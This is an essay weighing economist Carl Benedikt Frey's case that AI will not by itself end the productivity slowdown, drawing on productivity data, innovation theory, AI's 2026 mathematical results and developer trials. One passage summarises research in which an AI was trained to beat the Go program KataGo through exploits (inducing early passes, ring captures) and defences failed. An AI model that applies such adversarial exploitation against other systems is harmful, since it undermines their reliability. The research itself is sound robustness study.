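# Carl Benedikt Frey on why AI alone will not end the productivity slowdown

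## The productivity slowdown and what Frey expects from AI

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist and economic historian, is Associate Professor of AI and Work at the University of Oxford. In *How Progress Ends* (2025), and in essays and interviews from 2025 and 2026, he argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will not by itself end the productivity slowdown. Productivity has grown slowly in rich countries since the 1970s, except during one period of faster growth in the United States.

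### What productivity means

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Suppose a bakery makes 100 loaves in ten hours of work, or ten loaves an hour. It then buys more ovens, which raises its capital by 30 per cent, and makes 120 loaves in the same ten hours. Its labour productivity has risen by 20 per cent.

Some of that gain comes simply from having more ovens. Total factor productivity (TFP) is what remains after subtracting it: the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. If capital earns a third of the bakery's income and labour two thirds, the sum runs:

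TFP growth = output growth − (⅓ × capital growth) − (⅔ × growth in hours) = 20 − 10 − 0 = 10 per cent

Those 10 points would include gains from a better recipe or kitchen layout, but also gains from bakers working faster before a holiday. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, a regional arm of the US central bank, therefore also publishes a "utilisation-adjusted" TFP series, which removes estimated changes in how hard people work and how long machines run each week. If faster work accounts for 4 of the bakery's 10 points, its adjusted TFP has grown by 6 per cent.

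In *AI alone cannot solve the productivity puzzle*, a Financial Times essay from July 2025, Frey (2025) writes that advanced economies raised their productivity by around 2 per cent a year during the 1990s, but by only some 0.8 per cent a year over the last ten years. Over 35 years, output per hour doubles at the first rate and rises by about 32 per cent at the second. If pay keeps pace with productivity and hours stay the same, someone earning 50,000 dollars ends up with 100,000 in the first case and about 66,000 in the second.

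### From the 1970s to 2026

The American record has one bright patch. Productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s, picked up to roughly 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and then faded, as Frey recounts in an essay of April 2026 that Social Europe reprinted as *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, a San Francisco Fed briefing, gives the annual growth rates for the US business sector since the burst began:

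| Period | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Much of the current disagreement comes from the last row. Growth in output per hour has recovered more than half of what it lost after 2004, but TFP growth has recovered very little. People who see a revival tend to cite output per hour, while those who doubt one tend to cite TFP.

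### The argument from computers, cars and electricity

Frey's case for low expectations starts with computers. The personal computer and the internet put the world's stored knowledge in people's pockets, connected scientists across continents, and gave researchers immediate access to material that once took days or weeks to arrive. In *Why progress stops*, an interview with Pethokoukis, Frey said that if someone had told him in 1995 that all this would produce faster growth for about ten years and then peter out, he would have thought them "nuts". Yet that is what happened, mostly in the United States. Frey infers that a technology's usefulness cannot be enough to produce lasting growth, since few tools have been more useful than these.

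Frey's explanation centers on new industries, and he gives it most fully in Info-Tech's podcast interview *AI Bust*. The car industry was in its day the largest industrial undertaking the world had seen. It gave rise to firms that made components, firms that made the machine tools for those components, and then road haulage, travel and mass tourism. Electricity led to a household appliance industry. Computers also created jobs and industries, but in his view on a much smaller scale and in a few places, such as the San Francisco Bay Area.

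A cheaper way of making an existing product stops raising productivity once everyone has adopted it, while a new product starts another round of investment and cost-cutting. Frey says that if the world had only automated since 1800, it would have productive farms and cheap textiles but no antibiotics, vaccines or aeroplanes. He groups AI with the computer because every application he can think of is either automation or an improvement to an existing process.

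The analogy rests on a handful of technologies, and on examples of new industries rather than a count of the jobs or output they created. It is also a weaker guide to timing than it may seem. Frey notes that electricity took around four decades to appear in the productivity statistics and that steam also took decades. If AI follows the same pattern, weak productivity figures in 2026 are to be expected whether the eventual gain is large or small.

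AI could also break the pattern. Frey grants that it might spread faster, since anyone can download it to a phone. Computers mostly shortened the wait for information, while AI writes the text or code itself. Frey concludes from this that AI is even less likely than the computer to raise productivity, because somebody competent still has to check what it produces, which he calls the verification tax. An optimist would conclude instead that AI reaches a larger share of what people are paid for. The most important difference would be if AI helped to invent new products, which would group it with cars and electricity. Frey allows for this, so his argument depends on how likely it is.

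Frey thinks building data centres today is a riskier bet than building roads, railways and power grids was. People broadly understood the science behind the technologies that earlier infrastructure served. Data-centre equipment also seems to have a shorter life, and nobody knows whether large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are the final design. He compares these models to early steam engines, which burned so much fuel that they were useful for little except draining coal mines until James Watt added the separate condenser. A similar improvement in AI could make today's data centres obsolete but increase AI's eventual benefits, so the risk is more a concern for today's investors than a reason to doubt AI.

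Even a repeat of the computer age's productivity gains would be worth having. Nine years of growth at 3.3 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent would leave output per hour about 17 per cent higher than otherwise, and that gain would remain after growth slowed.

### What Frey claims

Frey expects AI to boost productivity somewhat and would be "very surprised" if it did not. But he expects the boost to be smaller than many people hope, and possibly very short-lived, unless AI leads to new types of products and, through them, new industries. In the April 2026 essay, he writes that the world would be fortunate if AI matched even the brief burst of productivity growth in the computer era.

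In the Info-Tech interview, Frey says he is not sceptical about AI's potential, though people easily mistake his argument for the view that AI does not work. In his account, growth stalls when societies go on refining old technologies while incumbents and rules keep new ones out, and it can start again when something new gets through. Because this claim is conditional, it is more defensible than a flat prediction of stagnation, but it is also harder to refute, since it would fit either a weak decade or a strong one in which AI had created new industries.

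Frey's conclusion has changed little since the summer of 2025, but his reasons have shifted. In the Financial Times essay he focused on discovery, arguing that efficiency alone does not bring breakthroughs and that language models lean towards the existing consensus. Talking to Pethokoukis about the newly published book, he put more weight on lobbying, regulation and other barriers to new firms. By April 2026 his main concern was the effort needed to check AI output. Any of these arguments could fail without the others. Easy and reliable checking, for example, would answer the April essay but not the one about discovery. On 22 November 2026 MoneyWeek published an interview by Partridge (2026), *Carl Benedikt Frey*, under the headline "Don't expect AI to work miracles". According to its summary, Frey explains why new technology, including AI, does not necessarily boost productivity.

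### Frey's two numbers, and the latest ones

In the April essay, Frey cited two figures as evidence that nothing big had happened yet. Headline labour productivity grew at an annualised 1.8 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025, but a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder showed it growing just 0.2 per cent year on year.

Frey's second figure, 0.2 per cent, is growth in total factor productivity (TFP) adjusted for utilisation, not growth in labour productivity. The series he links, the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, adjusts TFP for utilisation and lists labour productivity separately, without that adjustment. The 1.8 per cent comes from a release by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's statistical agency for work and prices, which Used Car News reprints as *Productivity Increased in Q4*. That release puts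 labour productivity 2.5 per cent above its level of a year earlier. Frey also compared a single quarter at an annual rate with a change over a full year. Using full-year changes for both, labour productivity grew 2.5 per cent and adjusted TFP 0.2 per cent.

The slip matters, because a reader of the essay would think that Americans were producing hardly more per hour than a year before. It does not sink the argument. TFP is the better measure for a claim about technology, and the adjusted figure has since turned negative:

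| US measure | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, one quarter at an annual rate | 1.8% | 3.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Labour productivity, change on a year earlier | 2.5% | 2.1% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Utilisation-adjusted TFP, change on a year earlier | 0.2% | −0.4% (second quarter of 2026) |

In the US labour figures released on 5 November 2026, third-quarter output rose at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent and hours rose by 0.1 per cent, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the 2007 to 2019 business cycle, according to the same release. The year-on-year increase of 2.1 per cent, also the headline figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is a steadier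 guide because quarterly growth is volatile.

The San Francisco Fed estimates that unadjusted TFP grew by 1.1 per cent over the four quarters to mid-2026, while utilisation rose by about 1.5 per cent, so TFP adjusted for utilisation fell. These August figures are provisional, and the Bureau has since raised its estimate of second-quarter labour productivity growth from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. If that revision passed fully into TFP, it would add about 0.2 points to adjusted growth for the year, which would still be below zero.

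### Is AI already in the data?

Some economists think the slowdown may be ending. In *Q1 2026*, written for the Productivity Institute, Fleming (2026) declared a US productivity revival when year-on-year growth reached 2.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) gives more specific evidence. Output per worker in the sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17 per cent in the whole economy. The sector always outpaces the rest, but its average growth since 2010 was 7.68 per cent.

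The information sector accounts for only 1.8 per cent of employment, but on the blog's base figures a worker there produces about four times the national average, so the sector makes up about 7 per cent of output. Six extra percentage points of growth in the sector therefore add roughly 0.4 of a percentage point to the national rate. The calculation is rough, and the sector includes data centres, where output per worker rises when companies install more machines, but a contribution of that size would be visible in the national figures.

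Li compared industries and found weaker evidence of an AI effect. The heaviest users of AI in the US are professional services, information, finance and education. If AI were behind the acceleration, these industries should be adding more to national productivity growth than they did before the pandemic. Only professional services contributed more in 2024 and 2025 than in 2006 to 2019. Li's comparison stops before the first half of 2026, so it does not contradict the St. Louis figures, but it suggests that any AI effect was narrow until then.

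Investment and utilisation offer another explanation. Li calculates that they accounted for 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5 per cent annual growth in labour productivity since 2023, nearly double their earlier contribution. This explanation still gives AI a role, because some of the investment is in AI, but it implies that companies have raised output per hour by buying more equipment and that the gains may stop when they stop spending.

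Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), by the economist James Hamilton, attributes the big difference in growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 to inventories, meaning goods that firms had made but not yet sold. AI investment was very large, but much of it went on imports, which add nothing to American output. Economists who spoke to Marketplace for *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) pointed to weak hiring and slow growth in the labour force. These explain why hours were low, but not why output kept rising without more hours, which AI might explain. Schneider's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (2026) reports that Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, places any productivity payoff later still and thinks the AI build-out is for now adding to demand and inflation.

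The computer boom of the 1990s, the precedent that Frey uses, is also the best argument for patience. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster estimated the probability that the US had entered a lasting period of fast growth. With data to the end of 2025, they got 57 per cent from labour productivity and only 21 per cent from adjusted TFP. When they ran the model using only data up to 1997, labour productivity again gave the more hopeful signal, and neither measure made it certain that a boom was under way, although one was. Low TFP in 2026 is therefore compatible with another burst like the computer boom, which is about the best that Frey expects. To count as evidence against him, adjusted TFP would have to grow at about 2 per cent, as it did from 1996 to 2004, and continue to do so after data-centre spending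 levels off.

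## Exploration: which institutions allow it, and whether AI can do it

Productivity figures can show that a burst of growth has begun, but not whether it will last. Frey thinks this depends on exploration, which means trying ideas, products or methods whose value nobody yet knows. He contrasts it with exploitation, which in innovation studies means refining existing inventions, making them cheaper and scaling them up. His book *How Progress Ends* is largely a history of societies that did well at either exploration or exploitation and then needed the other.

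### The mechanism in five steps

Frey sets out the core of the argument on Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*, a podcast about how capitalism works:

1. Nobody can tell in advance which new idea will succeed, so exploration needs many independent backers making different bets.
2. Once an idea works, scale matters more. The Model T became a car for ordinary people because Ford was big enough to keep cutting the cost of making it. Central direction also works better at this stage, since officials can judge one factory by comparing it with another.
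3. The returns to refining the same technology diminish.
4. Firms that grew large on the old technology now have something to defend. Frey's example is Kodak: a company that fears for its existing revenue is less likely to launch the product that would replace it.
5. Growth stalls until something new gets through.

An odd idea is more likely to find backing when there are more potential funders. Suppose it has a one in ten chance of persuading any given funder. With four funders, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. With fifty, it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 per cent. This assumes that funders decide independently. If they all follow the same fashion, having fifty funders instead of one barely improves the idea's chances.

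### The Soviet engineer, Google and Japan

A Soviet aircraft engineer who wanted money for a prototype could ask the Red Army and, if it refused, perhaps two or three other places. If they refused too, the project ended. In the United States, Google was a risky investment in 1999 because Yahoo and AltaVista dominated internet search. The investment firm Bessemer turned it down, but Google found money elsewhere. Frey told Pethokoukis that this difference in funding options helps to explain why the Soviet Union could grow for about four decades by scaling up heavy industry, yet contributed almost nothing to the computer revolution.

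Reviewers have attacked both halves of the comparison. Jewell, in *Book Review*, points out that Google had the wealthy venture capital firms Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins behind it and grew by buying competitors, so its success hardly came from garage tinkering. But Frey's argument only requires that Google had a second investor to ask, however rich. The *Claremont Review of Books* objects that Soviet growth figures consist mostly of party claims. If so, Frey has less evidence that central planning is good at exploitation. His point about exploration still holds, because it rests on the computers that the Soviet Union failed to develop.

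Japan is a better test because it clearly caught up. In the late nineteenth century its government scouted foreign technology, set up pilot projects and sold them to private conglomerates, which scaled them. After the Second World War the occupation authorities tried to introduce American-style competition law, but the effort soon ended and the conglomerates regrouped. Members of each group shared technology and traded steadily with one another, which made it hard for outsiders to enter. By the 1980s Americans feared that Japan would overtake them. But Japan then missed the shift from hardware to software and the rise of e-commerce, as Frey tells Info-Tech.

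Frey credits American antitrust cases with much of the difference. Pressure from one case led IBM to sell software separately from hardware, which gave independent software firms a market. Another case broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T. When the government opened ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to wider use, no single carrier could shelve it because it had no obvious commercial purpose.

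Frey concedes that people can debate how much the lawsuit forced IBM to act. Japan also suffered a property and stock market crash around 1990, which would have hurt growth under any competition policy. The case therefore supports the claim that a system built around established groups can excel at catching up and still miss a change of direction, but not the broader claim that closed markets end growth.

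### Why the United States may explore less

Frey says that business dynamism, the rate at which new firms enter, grow and displace old ones, has fallen even though cloud computing and the internet have made it much cheaper to start a company. He infers that something is more than offsetting the lower costs, and he suggests several possible causes. Corporate lobbying has roughly doubled since the 1990s, and he links it to rules that protect existing firms. Some patent examiners grant weak patents to large companies and later take jobs with them. Some companies buy promising rivals in order to shut them down.

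The best-known study of these "killer acquisitions" covers the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found that buyers were less likely to continue developing a drug if it overlapped with something they already sold. They estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. Possible medicines were lost, but more than nine in ten purchases had some other purpose. Killer acquisitions on this scale are far too few to explain a slowdown across the whole economy.

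In software, Frey worries more about patents. A drug usually has a few clear patents, while a digital product may involve a thousand overlapping ones, and firms often learn what a patent covers only in court. On *Capitalisn't*, he cites an estimate by the economist James Bessen that, outside drugs and chemicals, litigation costs firms more than their patents are worth to them. Large companies can trade patents with one another, but start-ups have few to offer in exchange.

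Frey would rather make it easier for young firms to stay independent than break up Google or Meta, because he thinks a breakup would mostly replace one platform with another. Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all listed on the stock market, whereas YouTube, Instagram and WhatsApp sold to larger companies.

Pethokoukis objected that people had called the big technology companies unbeatable for years, and then OpenAI and Anthropic appeared. Frey largely agreed. He said that dramatic shifts in technology are the most important way to dislodge incumbents, which often see a shift coming but cannot respond without damaging their own business. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Google probably held back from launching anything like ChatGPT because it feared hurting its search business. Even so, Frey argued that anti-competitive practices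 are harmful and that governments need tools to deter them.

This reply is a sizable concession. If big technological shifts are what unseat incumbents, and AI is such a shift, then the barriers on Frey's list did not stop the most important new entrants of the period. Those barriers may still matter for the thousands of smaller firms that would have to turn AI into new products, and Frey's theory of growth depends on these firms.

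### Bell Labs, and other trouble for the theory

Jewell's strongest counterexample is Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. It did some of the most exploratory research of the twentieth century inside a regulated monopoly, whose telephone profits paid for long-term work. This contradicts the first step of the mechanism, at least in its simple form.

I think the example forces an amendment rather than a retreat.

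A monopoly can explore if it has steady profits and a reason to spend them on research, but other firms may have to turn its discoveries into products. Frey's *How Progress Ends* describes how a legal settlement with AT&T spread the transistor, a Bell Labs invention, to other firms. Similarly, OpenAI built products using the transformer, which Google invented.

*No guide for the future*, a review from the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, objects that the theory gives no way to tell when to switch from exploration to scale, or which phase the world is in now. Frey answers this in part by placing electric cars and solar power in the exploitation phase, but he says he is less sure about AI. That uncertainty makes the theory hard to use for forecasting.

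The hosts of *Capitalisn't* think he also underestimates China. Luigi Zingales suggests that modern censorship can block political content while letting scientific content through, which Soviet censors could not do. Frey replies that access to information is not the main constraint. He expects China to suffer from restrictions on international collaboration and from its difficulty in attracting foreign talent.

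### More projects instead of deeper ones

Frey thinks incentives inside universities also discourage exploration. He told Info-Tech that a better research tool lets a scientist either "dig deeper or just drill more holes". Academics have drilled more holes because they must publish or perish. In the Financial Times essay, Frey compares this to the economist Gary Becker's account of family size, in which parents with more children can invest less in each. He cites large studies which find that inventors who work on more projects at once are less likely to produce a breakthrough.

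Research has certainly become less productive by one common measure. Bloom, Jones and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), divide the growth that research produces by the number of researchers:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips fell by the same factor. In a 2025 talk reported by DLD, Frey said it took 17 times as many engineers as in 1982.

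The fall has at least two possible explanations. Scientists may be spreading themselves too thinly, as Frey says, or the easier discoveries may be gone. If they are gone, better incentives would help less, and AI that supplied a huge amount of extra research effort would help more.

Frey's other evidence is that papers and patents have become less disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk made this claim in *Nature* in 2023, using an index that runs from −1 to 1. It looks at later papers that cite a given paper, the older works in its reference list, or both:

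index = (papers citing only it − papers citing both) ÷ (all papers citing it, its references or both)

If six later papers cite only the new work, two cite both the new work and its references, and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. A high score suggests that the new work has made its predecessors less relevant. The average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010.

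Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute the decline to flaws in the data. If a database records a paper with no references, later work cannot cite those references, so the paper scores 1 for disruptiveness once anyone cites it. A falling share of such records would make science look less disruptive even if nothing had changed. The original team replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that a significant decline remains with the critics' own dataset, index and exclusions, and that nearly 100 studies have documented a decline. The direction of the trend therefore looks more certain than the size first reported. Neither side's figures show that juggling projects caused the decline.

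Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) test Frey's worry about AI more closely in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. To measure breadth, the team placed papers in a mathematical space where similar topics sit close together, then compared the spread of equal-sized batches. The spread of AI papers was 4.63 per cent smaller, apparently because researchers applied AI in areas that already had plenty of data. Follow-on engagement between scientists was 22 per cent lower.

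This fits Frey's argument about quantity, but the narrowing is modest. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total. Most of the evidence concerns older machine learning, and the results for generative AI are preliminary. The study also leaves out mathematics and computer science, where AI has since made its most striking discoveries.

### What the Go example shows

Frey doubts that AI can explore, and his reasons go beyond incentives. In 2025 he wrote that language models "gravitate towards the statistical consensus". He argued that a model trained before Galileo would have put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and that one trained on nineteenth-century texts would have ruled out human flight. He added that decisive leaps of insight still came from humans.

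Frey's favourite example of this weakness comes from the board game Go. The program AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016, yet human amateurs with ordinary computers later beat the best programs by leading them into unfamiliar positions. His account is broadly right but omits who found the winning strategy.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an AI solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It began with random play and learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early. When the researchers blocked that, it learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until late in the game, often until the move before the capture. The attacking AI won more than 97 per cent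 of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but it lost to human amateurs.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the game records and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games without computer help. But an AI had discovered the attack, with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Later defences had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Training on examples of the ring attack stopped the original attacker, but a retrained version won 92 per cent of games. After nine rounds of attack and defence, a new attacker still won 81 per cent of games against the final defender at one superhuman setting, though it was trained with less than 5 per cent as much compute. Switching to a different kind of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

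Frey is therefore right that excellent average performance can hide a basic failure in unfamiliar situations. But the same episode counts against his view of AI and exploration, because an AI found the flaw. KataGo had been public for years, and as far as the researchers knew, no human had exploited the flaw before then.

### The discoveries of 2026

Mathematics and computer science have since provided a much stronger test. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Anthropic's Claude had solved a problem he had worked on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes his praise for its "creative problem solving". In October OpenAI released 372 results from an internal model. The company had tried about 4,000 open problems, with roughly three hours of heavy computation on each, according to *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) and earlier posts on the same blog.

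One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, described the proof's central construction as completely new and "alien". A machine that only repeated its sources would be unlikely to produce such a construction.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an even more direct test, because AI overturned the consensus. It dates from 1999 and concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a computer must set *n* yes-or-no switches so that every condition on a list holds. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, any method must take time that grows exponentially with *n*, and researchers had assumed it was true in hundreds of papers. In October 2026 OpenAI's model refuted it with a method whose running time grows roughly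 as exp(*n*/√log *n*), which is slower growth than any exponential in *n*.

Anthropic announced its own refutation the same day. Its paper names Claude as the sole author and states that Claude found the core algorithm without human intervention, according to *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng).

These results refute the claim that decisive insights remain human, at least in mathematics and theoretical computer science. They also show that a model trained on a consensus can depart from it. An AI model can check an unpopular mathematical idea by proving it, but a claim about planets, drugs or batteries needs new observations, like those Galileo made with his telescope to support his argument.

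Humans also chose the problems. In an earlier Anthropic project, a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Anthropic says that after more encouragement, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new partial result. AI made it much easier to try ideas that might fail, which should help exploration, but a person still had to decide that the question was worth asking.

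Proving a theorem does not by itself create a new industry. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 switches, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Aaronson wrote on 9 October, before that result, that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's discoveries, but had no doubt that some of the ideas would eventually prove useful. So Frey's economic claim is still open, even though his claim about insight has failed in these fields.

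### Is the era of scaling over?

Early in 2026, Frey said in the World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity* that AI's "era of scaling", in which companies improved models by adding data and computing power, was gradually ending. He said the field now needed new ideas and more decentralised research. ICAEW's *Is AI the cure for economic stagnation?* (2025) reports his earlier argument that language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but improved very little on basic reasoning tests.

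That evidence was out of date when he used it. The *Claremont Review* describes the test in his book as ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed by the computer scientist François Chollet, on which an OpenAI model scored about 5 per cent. In December 2024 Chollet reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 per cent. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason through problems step by step, so the jump supports Frey's view that making models bigger was not enough on its own, but it also undermines any suggestion that progress had stalled.

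Evidence from late 2026 supports the same conclusion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) reports that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, although standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

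Frey was right about the importance of new ideas, but the need for them has not slowed AI down. His call for decentralisation has less support, because these gains came from inside a few very large companies. Those companies compete, and a researcher turned down by one can try another, unlike the Soviet engineer. But only a few organisations can afford to test an idea at the largest scale, and most of them are investing in the same kind of model.

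## Diffusion: from using AI to producing more

A new idea raises productivity only once firms use it, and Frey expects AI to disappoint here too. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and countries until it changes how work is done. A law firm has adopted AI once it gives all its lawyers a model that can draft contracts, but its productivity rises only if they finish more contracts, or better ones, in the same hours.

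Heavy use of AI can add little to measured output. Frey (2026), in *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork*, cites a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which nearly three quarters of the messages were unrelated to work. Some of this use replaces paid services, as when people file their own taxes with a chatbot's help. The statistics then no longer include the accountant's paid hours and don't count the client's time, so measured productivity can rise even though part of the work has only moved into the home. The statistics also leave out benefits such as the savings of one family, who used a chatbot to find errors in a hospital bill and cut it from 195,000 dollars to under 33,000.

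### A formula for the whole economy

Economists have tried to get from capability to output with a single multiplication. Daron Acemoglu set it out in 2024, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, reused it with other inputs:

TFP gain = share of GDP from exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of the value produced

A task is "exposed" if AI could make it much quicker. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two versions side by side:

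| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The results differ about tenfold, and the share of exposed tasks explains more of the gap than any other input. If Acemoglu had used a share of 60 per cent and changed nothing else, his estimate of the ten-year gain would have been 2 per cent.

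Acemoglu's 20 per cent comes from research that assessed, task by task, where language models could save time. Aghion and Bunel's 60 per cent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. It is their weakest input, because it is a share of tasks and they assume that the share of GDP is similar. Acemoglu's weakest input is the share worth automating, which he took from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, which seems more reasonable than holding them constant for a decade.

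A 2026 paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, which the MIT Stone Center has added to its comparison, gives three scenarios, with TFP gains over six years ranging from 0.7 to 13.4 per cent. With a range that wide, the formula is more useful for finding where estimates disagree than for deciding which is right.

The formula also counts only savings on existing work. It omits new products and AI that speeds up research, and Aghion and Bunel say that leaving out faster research could make their estimate too low. Like Frey, they expect the gains from cheaper production to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI, but their central estimate would roughly double the recent rate of US TFP growth while the gains last.

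### The verification tax

Frey's April essay, which Social Europe reprinted, gives a reason to expect a small cost saving. A spreadsheet may carry a typing error through every column, but it does not invent arithmetic. A language model can cite a court case that never took place. Frey argues as follows:

1. AI produces work that looks finished but may be wrong in plausible ways.
2. In fields such as law, medicine and engineering, somebody is accountable for the result and has to check it.
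3. Checking takes the expertise that AI was meant to replace.
4. The net gain is therefore the time saved on drafting minus the time spent on checking.

Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a report. With AI, she spends 5 minutes on instructions and gets a draft at once. If checking takes 20 minutes, she finishes in 25. If the draft is bad and takes 65 minutes to check and repair, she needs 70, which is longer than writing it herself. A faster model could save her at most 5 more minutes, so whether AI saves her time depends almost entirely on how long checking and repair take.

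Frey takes the general point from the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, who argue that as the cost of producing work approaches zero, people's capacity to check it becomes the limit. MIT Sloan (2026), where Catalini works, summarises the claim more starkly, saying that biology fixes the time a person needs to check something.

But people already check each other's work. A law partner, for example, reads a junior's draft before it goes out. If she needs 20 minutes to review a junior's draft and 30 to review an AI draft, AI adds 10 minutes of review. Subtracting the full review time from the time AI saves, as Frey does, is right for work that nobody used to review, but it understates AI's gains in the many offices where review was routine.

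### Frey's two studies

Frey's example of AI working well comes from a study of an American customer-service company. The company gradually gave its staff a tool that suggested replies during online chats. Average productivity rose by about 14 per cent, with novices improving far more and the most experienced staff hardly gaining. Frey attributes these results to standardised tasks and answers that were easy to judge. Aghion and Bunel treat 14 per cent as the gain in the first month and report that it levelled off at about 25 per cent after three months, so the example may favour AI more than Frey suggests.

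His unfavourable example is a trial by METR. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

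Frey attributes the delay to prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Only reviewing and correcting are verification, so the 19 per cent figure overstates the verification tax even for these developers. He also leaves out a much larger set of trials with the opposite result. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company. Developers with an AI tool that suggested code completed 26 per cent more tasks, though with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Less experienced developers gained more.

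METR's own result changed as well. In February 2026, two months before Frey's essay, METR (2026) reported on a second trial with newer tools. The trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals include zero.

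The real gain was probably larger, because the study tended to miss the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which may have put off others. It considers the new figures very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, but thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than it had a year before. Frey should therefore not have used the 19 per cent slowdown, which was measured in early 2025, as a guide to 2026.

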